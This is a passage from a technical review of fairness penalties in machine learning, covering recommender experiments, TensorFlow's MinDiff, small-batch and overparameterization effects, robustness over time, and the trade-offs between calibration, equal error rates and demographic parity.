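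Their first experiment simulated 400 students and 300 courses. In the hardest setting, women who liked science and men who did not were scarce, and students of each type tended to rate different kinds of course. The results compare predictions with the students' true preferences for courses they had not rated:

| Penalty | Squared error | Value unfairness | Mean score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.317 | 0.649 | 0.362 |
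| Value unfairness | 0.130 | 0.245 | 0.324 |
| Mean score gap | 0.324 | 0.697 | 0.251 |

Penalising value unfairness improved both fairness and accuracy, while penalising the gap in mean scores made value unfairness worse. But in the simulation, men and women had the same true liking for science courses only if they belonged to matching types. The researchers set the proportions of those types, so the result depends on the imbalance they built in.

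The effects on real data were much smaller. Yao and Huang used ratings by 2,953 users of 1,006 films from MovieLens, a public dataset, in genres that men and women rate differently or with different frequency. Each of the four new penalties reduced the unfairness measure it targets by only 2% to 5%, with almost no change in squared error. Value unfairness, for example, fell from 0.234 to 0.223. A penalty on the gap in mean scores reduced that gap from 0.036 to 0.010, but it was already small on a scale of one to five stars. Yao and Huang warn that when ratings are sparse, fairness on the training data does not always carry over to new predictions.

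These penalties compare users, whereas Google's pairwise penalty compares items. Wan, Ni and colleagues (2019) combine both comparisons in *Addressing Marketing Bias in Product Recommendations*. They study whether the people pictured in a product's marketing affect who buys it and how well a recommender serves those buyers. Their data came from ModCloth, a women's clothing shop that shows some garments on models of different sizes, and from Amazon's electronics category, where the pictures may show men, women or both.

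Customers were more likely to choose products whose models resembled them. On ModCloth, larger customers made 7,038 purchases of clothes shown only on small models, about 755 fewer than expected if size and marketing were unrelated. Standard recommenders tended to predict ratings better for the more common combinations of customer and product, such as small customers buying clothes shown on both small and large models. The data can't prove that the pictures caused the purchasing pattern. For Amazon, the researchers also had to infer customers' gender from their clothing purchases, and could do so for only 11% of customers.

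Wan and colleagues call each combination of customer group and product group a market segment, and they penalise the dependence of prediction errors on the segment:

penalty = variance of errors between segments / average variance within segments

With two segments this equals r²/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between error and segment. It is close to r² when the correlation is weak but, unlike the correlation penalty, has no upper limit. The penalty applies to errors, so a model can still predict that a group dislikes a product, as long as it is not systematically wrong about that group. The developer can penalise dependence on the customer's group, the product's group, the combination of the two, or any mix of these.

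Wan and colleagues compared the penalised model with ordinary matrix factorisation, a version that gave small segments more weight, and a version that penalised the predicted ratings themselves. The error penalty generally gave fairer predictions and recommendations with little loss of accuracy. On the electronics data it also ranked products more accurately. They suspect this is because it stabilised training on very sparse ratings. Reweighting also helped, especially with the mix of recommended products.

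All of this work evaluates predictions on stored data. Equal errors also do not ensure a fair ranking. In the example with click rates of 70% and 30%, the two groups have equal squared errors, yet one group never ranks above the other.

### Company reports since 2019

Companies appear to have published very little on fairness penalties in live ranking systems since Google's two papers, and no report from 2024 to 2026 on a correlation or MMD penalty in such a system is well known. This may reflect secrecy as much as lack of use. In *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), researchers at Facebook observed that few fairness methods had reached production, or at least that few companies were willing to describe them. One exception they cite is LinkedIn, which in 2019 described a production system that balances men and women in recruiters' search results. The researchers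 suspect that practitioners avoid methods that make predictions less useful, and they themselves prefer to leave predictions alone and change how the system uses them.

Later work on penalties has moved away from ranking. *Towards A Scalable Solution for Improving Multi-Group Fairness in Compositional Classification* (2023) reduces the computation MinDiff needs to handle many groups in classifiers.

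In *From Models to Systems* (2024), Hsu, DiCiccio and colleagues at LinkedIn argue that fixing one model at a time can't make a recommender fair. A typical system has separate models to predict clicks, views and applications, and ranks items by a weighted sum of their predictions. Even perfect predictions give unequal results if the weights suit only one group.

Suppose one job has a 60% chance of a click and a 10% chance of an application, and another has a 30% chance of each. Users in group 1 value a click at 1 and an application at 0.5, so the first job is worth 0.65 to them and the second 0.45. Users in group 2 value a click at 0.5 and an application at 2, so the jobs are worth 0.5 and 0.75 to them. A system that uses group 1's weights recommends the first job to everyone, so group 2 gets the worse choice even though no prediction is wrong. Separate weights for each group would raise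 concerns about disparate treatment, so Hsu and colleagues search for a single set of weights that maximises average benefit minus the gap between groups. They use Bayesian optimisation, which tries some weights, observes the results and uses a statistical model to choose what to try next. They report that this method worked on synthetic and real datasets.

The retrieval stage can also create a gap between groups. Engineers often tune it for speed and for a single outcome such as clicks, so it may discard the items that one group values most before ranking. A pairwise penalty on the ranking model can't restore those items.

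Kwai, a short-video platform with over 100 million users, has tried to spread attention among creators without adding a fairness penalty to training. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) describes a system that also recommends from the creators' side, and measures success by how many of their new videos reach 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 views. The previous system used extra retrieval for videos that few people had seen and raised their ranking scores. Both systems aim to increase exposure for new videos, not equality between demographic groups.

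Companies that test methods against bias may not measure fairness. In the literature review *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), 54% of the studies covered measured only performance, 17% only fairness and 29% both. Industry papers and live experiments were the most likely to rely on performance measures such as click rates. A neutral effect on engagement, which both Google papers report, is therefore common evidence, but it doesn't show who benefited.

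Measuring fairness is hard when a company does not know which groups people belong to. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how LinkedIn measures fairness by race and ethnicity, which about 6% of its US members have disclosed in a voluntary survey. Because those members chose to answer, their results may not hold for everyone else. LinkedIn therefore uses surname, location and census data to estimate each member's probability of belonging to each of six categories. It adds random noise to the survey answers and combines them with these estimates.

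Two teams then compute the gaps together without seeing each other's data. One team holds the estimated probabilities, and the other holds the ranking scores and outcomes. Both encrypt their data, and the protocol decrypts only group totals. Each member counts towards every category in proportion to the estimated probabilities, instead of being assigned to one. LinkedIn has used this on two live ranking systems to check how they treat the people they rank and how well they serve the people who see the results.

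LinkedIn's protocol protects members' privacy by deleting the data on individual members after each measurement and revealing only the totals. It would not support a penalty like Google's, because a training penalty needs a group label or probability for each score in a batch to determine how that score should change.

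## Training in small batches, with few group labels and large networks

Developers often have few group labels and train on small batches, so each update relies on a rough estimate of the gap between groups. They want a smaller gap among people outside the training data, and a penalty that reaches zero in training may not produce one.

### A training step in TensorFlow's library

Google released MinDiff as part of Model Remediation, a library for TensorFlow. TensorFlow's *Integrating MinDiff without MinDiffModel* gives the code for one training step. The example uses a 30% sample of Adult (9,768 people) and assumes that the model misses high earners more often among women than among men. This is a gap in false negative rates, so the penalty compares only people with positive labels. Each step works as follows:

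1. The program takes a batch from each of three streams: 128 ordinary examples, 32 women with positive labels and 32 men with positive labels.
2. The model scores the 128 ordinary examples, and the program computes the main loss.
3. The model scores the other 64 people. The program computes the MMD between the women's and the men's scores and multiplies it by the penalty weight, which is 2 in the example.
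4. The program adds the two losses, computes the gradient of the sum and updates the parameters once.

The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so each update combines a push towards accuracy with a push towards equal scores. The 64 extra people affect the model only through the penalty, and including them means the model scores 50% more examples at each step.

Separate streams matter most when a group is rare. The sample contains only 385 women with positive labels, so an ordinary batch of 128 would include about five of them and 27 men with positive labels. TensorFlow's guide to preparing the data treats 385 as too few and uses all 1,179 women with positive labels from the full dataset. Even so, one pass through the sample takes 77 batches, which need 2,464 women with positive labels, so each woman would appear about twice.

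The guide also mistakenly describes a second way to build the two group streams as equivalent. That code selects people with negative labels, so a developer who copied it would penalise differences related to false positives while trying to fix false negatives.

Developers who don't want to write their own training step can wrap an existing model in MinDiffModel. According to TensorFlow, the wrapped model ignores the group streams when it makes predictions.

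### The library's guidance and its present state

TensorFlow's *MinDiff Requirements* advises developers to tune and evaluate their model before adding a MinDiff penalty. In past applications, MinDiff worked well with 5,000 examples in each group's data stream, more than four times the number of women labelled as earning over $50,000 in the Adult training data. TensorFlow describes the method as consistently effective for binary classifiers and experimental for everything else, including ranking. It warns that MinDiff will not work well if developers cannot reliably identify group members.

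The TensorFlow Model Remediation library, which implements MinDiff, is no longer under development. Ecosyste.ms' *TensorFlow Model Remediation*, an entry in a directory of open-source software, lists the code as archived and last changed in March 2023, and piwheels' *tensorflow-model-remediation* dates the last release to May 2022. TensorFlow's website still presents MinDiff as a way to achieve equality of opportunity. The penalty takes only a few lines of code, so MinDiff can be used without the library, but the old package is unlikely to get fixes.

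### When a batch contains one member of a group

Without separate streams, a batch may contain few or no people from a rare group. Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, trained networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA photographs, with sex as the group attribute. Blond people make up 15% of the dataset and 6% of them are men, so blond men make up 0.9%. A random batch of 128 photographs contains 1.2 blond men on average. About 31% of batches contain none, which leaves the penalty undefined, and another 37% contain exactly one.

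The usual estimate of squared MMD includes self-pairs, which compare each person with themselves and inflate the penalty when groups are small. If the groups do not differ and two random people have an average similarity of 0.44, the self-pairs add 0.035 on average for two groups of 32, and 0.59 for one blond man and 18 blond women. This excess also distorts training. It shrinks as the average similarity rises, so the model can lower it by giving everyone similar scores, even if the two groups already have the same distribution. Leaving out the self-pairs removes the excess but requires at least two people from each group, which only 32% of the random batches would have.

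Penalties that use an absolute value have a similar bias. Suppose the scores of men and women have the same distribution, with a standard deviation of 0.3, so the true mean score gap is zero. In a batch with 5 women and 27 men, the absolute gap is still about 0.12 on average. With 32 of each, it is about 0.06. The direction of the gap changes at random from batch to batch, so the penalty pushes women's scores up in one step and down in another.

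Rychener, Taşkesen and Kuhn (2022) prove a general version of this result in *Metrizing Fairness*. For a family of distances that includes MMD and the Wasserstein distance, a penalty computed directly from a sample is on average at least as large as its true value.

TensorFlow's *model_remediation.min_diff.losses.AdjustedMMDLoss* partly compensates for small groups by dividing the MMD by the sum of the variances of the two groups' mean scores. A mean of few scores has a high variance, so the penalty is smaller in batches where a group has few examples. But the variance also grows when the scores spread out, so the model may be able to lower this penalty without bringing the groups closer, as it can with the correlation penalty.

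### Methods with unbiased gradients

Computing the penalty on the whole dataset at every step would avoid the problem, but the computation MMD requires grows with the square of the number of people. Adult's training data contains about 32,560 people, or 530 million pairs. Rychener and colleagues show that small batches can give unbiased gradient estimates for both squared MMD and the squared difference between the groups' cumulative distributions. Their way of building batches biases the estimate of the main loss, so they also derive a correction for it. They report better trade-offs between accuracy and fairness than earlier methods, sometimes with training that is orders of magnitude faster.

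Their result suggests a simple fix for MinDiff. Dropping the self-pairs and drawing each group from its own stream makes the gradients of both the penalty and the main loss unbiased.

Lowy, Baharlouei and colleagues (2021), in *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization*, start from a different measure, the exponential Rényi mutual information:

Σ P(d, g)² / (P(d) × P(g)) − 1

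Like ordinary mutual information, it is zero when the decision d and the group g are independent. The difficulty is the division, because the ratio of two batch averages is a biased estimate of the ratio of the true averages. Lowy and colleagues get around it with an identity that, for two numbers a and b with b above zero, looks like this:

a² / b = the maximum over w of (2wa − w²b)

For any fixed w, the expression in brackets contains no division by an average, so a batch gives an unbiased estimate of it. Training alternates between updating the model to lower the total loss and updating w to raise it. This resembles adversarial training, but w is much simpler than the usual adversary and, under mild conditions, has a single best value for each state of the model. Lowy and colleagues prove that training with any batch size, even one, converges to a point where the loss is nearly flat, which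 need not be the best model.

On the Adult dataset with logistic regression, FERMI had a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than three other methods at every batch size tested, from 1 to 64 people. Batches of four worked almost as well as the full dataset. With a batch size of one, the other methods did no better than randomly replacing some of an ordinary model's predictions with "low income". The test did not include MinDiff, but FERMI also beat it when both used the full dataset. Small batches matter for larger models too, because limited memory often forces developers to use them.

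FERMI does not solve the problem of thresholds, however. It treats the score as the probability of a positive decision, so with two groups and two possible decisions the measure becomes:

p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀)² / (m̄ × (1 − m̄))

Here m̄ is the average score of everyone. The measure is zero whenever the groups' average scores match, as in the example of eight people. FERMI estimates its penalty more reliably than MinDiff estimates its own, but FERMI's penalty detects fewer kinds of difference between groups.

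How much the bias matters in practice is uncertain. *Dr. FERMI* (2023), which extends the method to changing data, reports that simply computing a fairness penalty on each batch prevents convergence and may even produce unfair models. Lowy and colleagues also classify MinDiff's gradients as biased and its convergence as unproven, though they suspect their technique could be used to prove it. But a small bias may only shift the point where training settles, and Google reduced its gaps with penalties of this kind.

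### Networks that fit their training data perfectly

Veldanda and colleagues found that a fairness penalty has nothing to correct in networks large enough to classify every training example correctly. Better gradients cannot help in that case. They tested MinDiff with the MMD penalty on two image datasets, using penalty weights of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and averaged ten runs for each setting.

The first dataset, Waterbirds, has 4,795 training images of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. Most waterbirds appear over water, so a model can learn to rely on the background. The background served as the group attribute. Veldanda and colleagues used a fixed, pretrained network to extract features from each image, expanded them into between 10 and 10,000 random features, and trained a logistic regression on the result. With about 400 or more random features, the model fitted its training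 data perfectly. Below that width, larger MinDiff penalty weights substantially reduced the gap in false negative rates, with a small loss of accuracy, but above it MinDiff changed neither the gap nor the error.

One study trained whole networks on 162,770 CelebA photographs and varied the number of channels in the first block from 1 to 64. Networks with about 11 or more channels in that block fitted the training data perfectly. The gap is the difference between the shares of blond men and blond women that the model fails to recognise as blond.

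| Width | Fits training data perfectly | Test error, λ = 0 | Test error, λ = 1.5 | Gap in points, λ = 0 | Gap in points, λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | No | 4.7% | 5.5% | 48.8 | 37.1 |
| 7 | No | 5.1% | 5.5% | 47.4 | 43.1 |
| 9 | No | 5.3% | 5.5% | 44.8 | 42.4 |
| 13 | Yes | 5.5% | 5.7% | 42.8 | 43.1 |
| 19 | Yes | 5.4% | 5.5% | 44.0 | 41.3 |
| 55 | Yes | 5.0% | 5.5% | 44.1 | 41.9 |
| 64 | Yes | 5.0% | 5.4% | 42.5 | 41.6 |

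The contrast on CelebA is weaker than Veldanda and colleagues suggest in their summary. MinDiff clearly helped only the smallest network in the table, which still had a gap of 37 points. The network of width 5 had the lowest error of all, although they state that large networks always have the lower error without a penalty.

Veldanda and colleagues explain this result by following the networks during training. After about 20,000 of the 48,000 steps, the large network's main loss reached zero, and so did its gap in false negative rates on the training data. It gave every blond man and woman in that data a score close to 1, so the two score distributions matched and the MMD had no gap to reduce. The network still missed many more blond men than blond women in new photographs. Veldanda and colleagues call this an "illusion of fairness". Lohaus and colleagues had seen flexible kernel models satisfy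 a constraint without treating groups more equally, but that happened because the constraint was a relaxation of the fairness criterion. For the large network, even a penalty on the exact error rates would be zero on the training data.

Veldanda and colleagues say this argument does not apply to demographic parity. When the groups have different shares of positive labels, even a network that fits every label fails that criterion, so a penalty on everyone's scores stays active. The penalty can then shrink only if the network gets some training labels wrong or becomes less confident about them. They did not test whether the smaller gap between groups carries over to new people.

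### Early stopping, weight decay and flooding

Veldanda and colleagues tried to keep large networks from reaching zero loss. Early stopping ends training when the loss on separate validation data begins to rise. Weight decay adds a penalty on large parameters. Flooding sets a floor b for the main loss L by replacing it with:

|L − b| + b

When L falls below b, the gradient reverses and pushes L back up. The main loss then hovers around b, and the network keeps making errors that MinDiff can equalise.

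To compare the remedies, they gave men and women separate decision thresholds, chosen to keep the gap at 10 points or less, and measured the remaining error. A lower figure therefore means better accuracy at a similar level of fairness. These are the errors on CelebA:

| Training method | Width 5 | Width 19 | Width 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No MinDiff | 5.92% | 6.51% | 5.76% |
| MinDiff, λ = 1.5 | 6.36% | 6.54% | 6.07% |
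| With weight decay of 0.001 | 5.82% | 6.53% | 5.08% |
| With weight decay of 0.1 | 6.15% | 5.82% | 6.57% |
| With early stopping | 6.37% | 5.63% | 4.70% |
| With flooding, b = 0.05 | 6.28% | 6.30% | 5.49% |
| With flooding, b = 0.1 | 6.30% | 5.25% | 4.67% |

MinDiff alone did no better than an ordinary model with separate thresholds at any of the three widths. Flooding and early stopping then cut the largest network's error by about 1.4 percentage points. The comparison includes no network with flooding or early stopping but without MinDiff, so part of the gain may come from less overfitting in general. With flooding, the largest network's error was even below the 4.99% of the ordinary network with a single threshold and no limit on the gap.

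The remedies also need tuning. The weaker weight decay helped the widest network and the stronger one harmed it, while at width 19 only the stronger one helped. Early stopping worked on CelebA when it was based on the main loss. When it was based on the total loss, the widest network's error was 6.80%, worse than with no early stopping. On Waterbirds, early stopping and weight decay worked best, and flooding helped only a little. Smaller batches of 8 or 32 helped only near the width at which the networks began to fit their training data perfectly.

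### Chest X-rays and faces

Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, had already reported that the fairness that penalties produce in training fails to carry over to new data in large networks. They fine-tuned a pretrained network to detect five conditions in a dataset of 223,413 chest X-rays, and compared its area under the curve (AUC) for men and women. AUC is the chance that the model gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it. The table shows the average AUC gap between men and women.

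| Penalty | Training images | Validation images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Difference in average loss | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| Equalized odds | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Demographic parity | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |

Two of the three penalties nearly doubled the gap on the test images. The third, on the difference in average loss, reduced the gap but increased the differences between age groups for one condition, consolidation. Cherepanova and colleagues also computed the penalties on images held out from the main loss. That didn't help, and they suspect the network overfitted to those images as well.

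The test set has only 234 images, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. On the roughly 44,700 validation images, the gap was tiny with or without a penalty, so much of the variation in the last column could be chance. The equalized odds penalty also averages errors over everyone in a group instead of over people with the same true label, a flaw that Zafar and colleagues corrected in their own constraint in 2019. None of the penalties targets the AUC directly.

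Their face recognition experiment had a larger test set of 9,177 photographs of 1,000 people. A model matched photographs of men correctly 94.9% of the time and photographs of women 90.7%. They changed the training loss to separate women's faces more widely. On new photographs of people the model had trained on, the gap fell from 6.3 to 1.4 points. On photographs of people it had never seen, the gap grew from 4.2 to 8.1 points. Randomly swapping the labels of 30% of the men's training photographs worked better, cutting the test gap from 4.6 to 3.0 points and slightly raising accuracy for women. This may be because swapped labels, like flooding, make the training data harder to fit perfectly.

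Pretraining does not remove the problem, since both the X-ray network and the Waterbirds model started from pretrained networks. Penalties can still work in much larger pretrained models, such as the language-model reward model with separate outputs for quality and length. Like a penalty for demographic parity, its penalty does not fall to zero just because the error rate is low, since it covers all answers, whether or not the model ranks them correctly.

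### Missing and wrong group labels

Lowy and colleagues tested how methods cope with missing labels by hiding the sex of 90% of the people in Adult, which left about 3,000 with a known group. FERMI did only slightly worse than with all the labels, while the other methods barely beat replacing predictions at random. But the researchers hid the labels at random, which keeps the gradients unbiased. In practice, people often choose whether to disclose their group, as Google's volunteers and LinkedIn's survey respondents did, and those who disclose it may differ from the rest.

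Wrong labels weaken a penalty in a predictable way if the errors are unrelated to the scores. Suppose a share a of the people recorded in group 1 really belong to group 0, and a share b of those recorded in group 0 really belong to group 1. Each recorded group is then a mixture of the two real ones, so:

recorded gap = (1 − a − b) × true gap

The squared MMD shrinks by the square of the same factor. If both shares are 10%, a true gap of 5 points is measured as 4, and the squared MMD falls by 36%. The penalty is still zero only when the real groups match, so a larger λ can make up for the label errors during training. But a developer who measures the result with the same labels will understate the gap.

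Errors in group labels distort the measured gap most for rare groups. If a group makes up 5% of the population and a random 5% of all group labels are wrong, half of the people recorded as members are not members. The measured gap is then about half the true one, and the squared MMD about a quarter. If the errors depend on the scores, for example because the system guesses the group from a postcode that also affects the score, no single factor corrects these measurements.

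The library also cannot use probabilities in place of group labels. According to TensorFlow's *model_remediation.min_diff.losses.MMDLoss*, group membership must be exactly 0 or 1, so a person with an estimated 70% chance of belonging to a group must be assigned entirely to one group or left out.

### New samples and later years

Measured fairness varies between samples from the same population. In *From Fragile to Certified*, Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025) repeatedly drew samples of 1,000 people from standard datasets and recomputed the gaps between groups. The results varied widely, both when they retrained the model on each sample and when they kept one model fixed. This happens because a sample can contain few people from the groups being compared. In the Adult dataset, a sample of 1,000 people contains about 36 high-earning women (those with positive labels), so if the model correctly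 identifies half of them, the standard error of that rate is about 8 percentage points.

A change in the population can undo much of a method's effect. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust is Your Fairness?*, trained models on Adult, which comes from US census data collected before 1996, and tested them on census data from 2015. They added the gap between the sexes in false positive rates to the gap in false negative rates:

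| Training method | Adult test data | 2015 data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15.5 | 14.7 |
| LAFTR | 12.0 | 14.8 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 5.9 | 12.4 |
| Curvature matching | 4.8 | 8.2 |

Adversarial debiasing removed 62% of the gap on the original data but only 16% on the later data. LAFTR, which Han and colleagues had found stable in training, was no fairer than ordinary training. Both methods are adversarial, so these results do not show how well the covariance, correlation or MMD penalties would work, but those penalties also match groups only on the training data.

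Wang and colleagues' own method, curvature matching, adds a penalty to adversarial training equal to the squared MMD between the two groups' loss curvatures. Curvature measures how sharply the loss bends around an example, and a sharp bend means that a small change in the data can greatly increase the error. Curvature matching kept the gap smallest in 2015, though the gap still rose by more than two thirds.

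Ehyaei and colleagues propose limiting the largest gap that could occur in any population within a chosen distance of the training sample. The developer chooses the distance, and a larger one broadens the guarantee but makes the requirement stricter. The guarantee covers changes in people's features, such as income or education, but assumes that the group labels and true labels are correct and that the mix of groups and outcomes stays the same.

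## What equal scores cost

A penalty that keeps groups equal on new data may still reduce accuracy too much. Part of the loss comes from the fairness criterion, because even the best model that meets it may make extra errors. The rest comes from the penalty, which can lead training to a less accurate model than the criterion requires. On Adult, for example, MMD reached a smaller gap than the correlation penalty and kept far more accuracy, so most of the correlation penalty's loss was avoidable.

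### The price of equal decision rates

Suppose two groups are the same size, and 50% of group A and 30% of group B have positive labels. A perfect predictor gives positive decisions to exactly those people. A predictor that gives both groups the same rate q, somewhere between 30% and 50%, must wrongly refuse at least 50% − q of group A and wrongly accept at least q − 30% of group B. These shares add up to 20 points whatever q is, so at least 10% of all decisions are wrong. The groups have equal error rates at q = 40%, but at q = 50% all the errors are in group B, and a fifth of its members get the wrong decision. Allowing a gap of 4 points between the groups' rates would reduce the minimum error to 8%.

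Requiring equal scores lowers accuracy because the groups have different base rates (shares of positive labels). A perfect predictor could meet a requirement of equal accuracy without losing any accuracy, as *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) notes, and *Group-based Fair Learning Leads to Counter-intuitive Predictions* (2019) notes the same for equality of opportunity. If the labels record past discrimination, however, some of the 10% "errors" may be corrections of it.

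Demographic parity usually reduces a real model's accuracy less than it would reduce a perfect predictor's, because many of a real model's predictions are uncertain. If someone has a probability r of a positive label, changing their decision from negative to positive adds 1 − 2r to the expected number of errors. This is 1 for a certain negative but 0.1 at r = 0.45, so a model can narrow the gap between groups with few extra errors by changing borderline decisions.

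### The pull towards the majority group

The calculation changes when the groups differ in size. Suppose group A makes up 80% of the population. Lowering its positive rate by one point causes errors for 0.8% of the population, while raising group B's by one point causes errors for 0.2%. Total error is therefore lowest when group A's rate stays the same and group B's rises from 30% to 50%. This causes errors for 4% of the population, all in group B, whereas lowering group A's rate to 30% would cause errors for 16%.

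Lei, Gohari and Farnia (2024), in *On the Inductive Biases of Demographic Parity-based Fair Learning Algorithms*, prove the general result. If one group has more than half the data and the features determine the label, the most accurate classifier that satisfies demographic parity gives every group the majority's rate of positive labels. If the developer tolerates a small violation ε, each group's rate stays within this distance of the majority's:

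(1/2 + 1/(4δ)) × ε

The majority's share of the data is 1/2 + δ, and ε is the sum of the differences between each group's decision rates and the overall rates. For an 80% majority, the factor is 1.33. The factor grows without limit as the groups approach equal size. This fits the first example, where every rate from 30% to 50% was equally good. Lei and colleagues prove weaker versions for penalties based on mutual information, maximal correlation and the measure used in FERMI. The results don't cover equalized odds or models trained with cross-entropy.

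When the model is unsure about people, both groups' thresholds move, but by different amounts. The total loss of accuracy is smallest when the last decision changed in each group loses the same expected accuracy per point of gap closed. With an 80% majority, thresholds of 0.55 for the majority and 0.30 for the minority meet this condition, because 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2 × 0.4. The minority's threshold moves four times as far from 0.5.

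Lei and colleagues tested the effect on samples of COMPAS and Adult in which one group made up 80% of the data. The penalty in the table uses a smoothed estimate of the gap in decision rates.

| Positive decision rate | COMPAS, majority (not white) | COMPAS, minority (white) | Adult, majority (men) | Adult, minority (women) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 54.0% | 25.3% | 26.0% | 7.7% |
| Penalty | 53.7% | 51.0% | 25.0% | 22.7% |
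| Penalty with reweighting | 38.4% | 37.5% | 16.6% | 15.4% |

The penalty barely changed the majority's rates. It doubled the share of white defendants predicted to reoffend and tripled the share of women predicted to earn a high income, so matching the majority's rates can hurt a minority or favour it. Accuracy fell by only 1 to 2 points, which is a poor measure of how many decisions changed for the minority. The pattern was similar in the Bank data, where the covariance constraint changed decisions only for the much smaller group.

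A test on CelebA photographs gave a more extreme result. The model predicted a person's sex, and the groups were blond people (80% of the sample) and everyone else. The penalty raised the share of non-blond people classed as women from 57.3% to 98.8%, while overall accuracy stayed almost the same.

The last row of the table shows the remedy that Lei and colleagues propose. During training, their method reweights the groups to the mix that gives the highest loss, within a set distance of the real mix. This moved the common rate to between the groups' original rates and lowered accuracy by less than one further point.

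The pull towards the majority also matters when several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. Lei and colleagues split the Adult dataset among four such participants, one with 80% women and three with 20%. With the penalty, the shared model was 74.8% accurate for the first participant, which would do better by staying out, since a fair model trained on its own data alone was 79.0% accurate. Reweighting raised the shared model's accuracy for that participant to 79.3%.

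### Calibration against equal error rates

People who use a score as a probability need it to be calibrated within each group. Otherwise a judge would have reason to read the same risk score differently for Black and white defendants. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) gives a short proof that calibration conflicts with equalized odds, which Kleinberg and colleagues had shown earlier.

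The proof uses error rates defined on scores. The false positive rate f is the average score among people with negative labels, and the false negative rate n is the average of 1 minus the score among people with positive labels. In a calibrated model, a group's average score equals its base rate μ, so:

μ = (1 − μ) × f + μ × (1 − n)

Rearranging gives:

n = f × (1 − μ) / μ

In a group with a base rate of 50%, the false negative rate equals the false positive rate. In a group with a base rate of 30%, it is 2.33 times the false positive rate. If both groups have a false positive rate of 0.20, their false negative rates are 0.20 and 0.47. The groups can match on both rates only if both rates are zero, which requires a perfect predictor.

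Google's correlation penalty equalises f, the average score among true negatives, between groups. If base rates differ and the model is imperfect, equalising f leaves the model either uncalibrated or with unequal false negative rates. In ranking, this conflict appeared as the extra exposure that Google's pairwise penalty gave to subgroup items.

A developer can keep calibration and equalise one of the two error rates, but Pleiss and colleagues prove that the best way to do so is no better than withholding information at random. Suppose the best available calibrated model has a false positive rate of 0.25 for group A, whose base rate is 50%, and 0.15 for group B, whose base rate is 30%. To raise group B's rate to 0.25, the system must ignore the features of two thirds of the group's members, chosen at random, and give each of them the group's base rate, 0.30, as a score. Group B's false negative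 rate rises from 0.35 to 0.58, and group A gains nothing. Pleiss and colleagues suggest that developers may do better to choose either calibration or equal error rates than to pursue a relaxed version of both.

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, reply that practitioners rarely need exact equality. They work with a version of the theorem by Chouldechova, which concerns decisions and replaces calibration with precision, the share of positive decisions that are correct:

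false positive rate = μ/(1 − μ) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − false negative rate)

If two groups have base rates of 50% and 30%, and a model has 90% precision and a 30% false negative rate for both, its false positive rates are 7.8% and 3.3%. A developer who tolerates gaps of 5 points could accept that difference. If precision is 70% instead, the false positive rates are 30.0% and 12.9%, a gap of 17 points.

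Bell and colleagues found, through analysis and experiments on five real datasets, that if small differences between groups are allowed, there are often many models that approximately equalise all three measures, even when base rates differ moderately. Limiting the number of positive decisions, such as by fixing the number of loans, can make these models easier to find. The experiments matter because a combination of rates can satisfy the equation even if no model can achieve it with the available features.

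Bell and colleagues suggest that gaps of 2, 5 or even 10 points may be acceptable, depending on the use. But in the example with 90% precision, one group's false positive rate is 2.3 times the other's, and a company that reports ratios, as Google did, would not call that equal. Bell and colleagues accept the theorem, so the dispute is about how much inequality to tolerate.

### When groups have different risks

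Equal error rates can also conflict with treating equally risky people alike. Suppose a court detains every defendant whose risk of committing a violent crime is at least 25%, and its risk estimates are exactly right. Every defendant in groups A and B has a risk of either 10% or 30%. Half of group A and a tenth of group B have the higher risk.

In group A, 80 of every 100 defendants would not commit a violent crime, and the court detains 35 of those 80, a false positive rate of 44%. In group B, 88 of every 100 would not, and the court detains 7 of those 88, a rate of 8%. The court applies the same rule to both groups. To lower group A's rate to 8%, it would have to release nine in eleven of that group's higher-risk defendants while still detaining all of group B's, who are equally risky.

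Error rates average over everyone on one side of the threshold, but whether a rule applies the same standard to both groups depends on how it treats people close to the threshold. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) calls this the problem of infra-marginality. Groups with different base rates must have different risk distributions, and groups with the same base rate can have them too.

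Corbett-Davies and Goel illustrate the problem with the COMPAS data from Broward County, where 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were later arrested for a violent offence. They assume that society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime, which gives a threshold of 25%. The optimal way to equalise false positive rates is then a threshold of 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The paper prints these the other way round, but only this order narrows the gap and fits its remark that white defendants face too strict a rule.) These thresholds would jail a white defendant with a 20% risk and release a Black defendant with a 30% risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that both groups could be worse off, because much of the harm from releasing high-risk defendants falls on their own communities.

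A higher false positive rate also doesn't prove that a model has worse information about a group. In Broward County, the model's AUC was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants. When Corbett-Davies and Goel worsened the predictions for Black defendants by replacing the estimates of high-risk and low-risk people with their average, the false positive rate fell. It matched the white rate once the AUC was down to 0.57, barely better than guessing, and the defendants still in detention were no longer the riskiest ones. Hiding information can lower a false positive rate, which counts decisions, but it raises the average score among true negatives, as it did for group B in the calibration example.

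The argument depends on accurate risk estimates. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that police arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same minor offences, and they recommend predicting violent offences, for which arrest records are probably less biased. They also accept that different thresholds can be justified when detention harms one group more, or when decisions have wide effects on society. Equalizing error rates doesn't avoid the problem if the errors are measured against biased records. Google's conditional equality of opportunity, which compares only items of similar difficulty, also assumes unbiased ratings.

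### Levelling down

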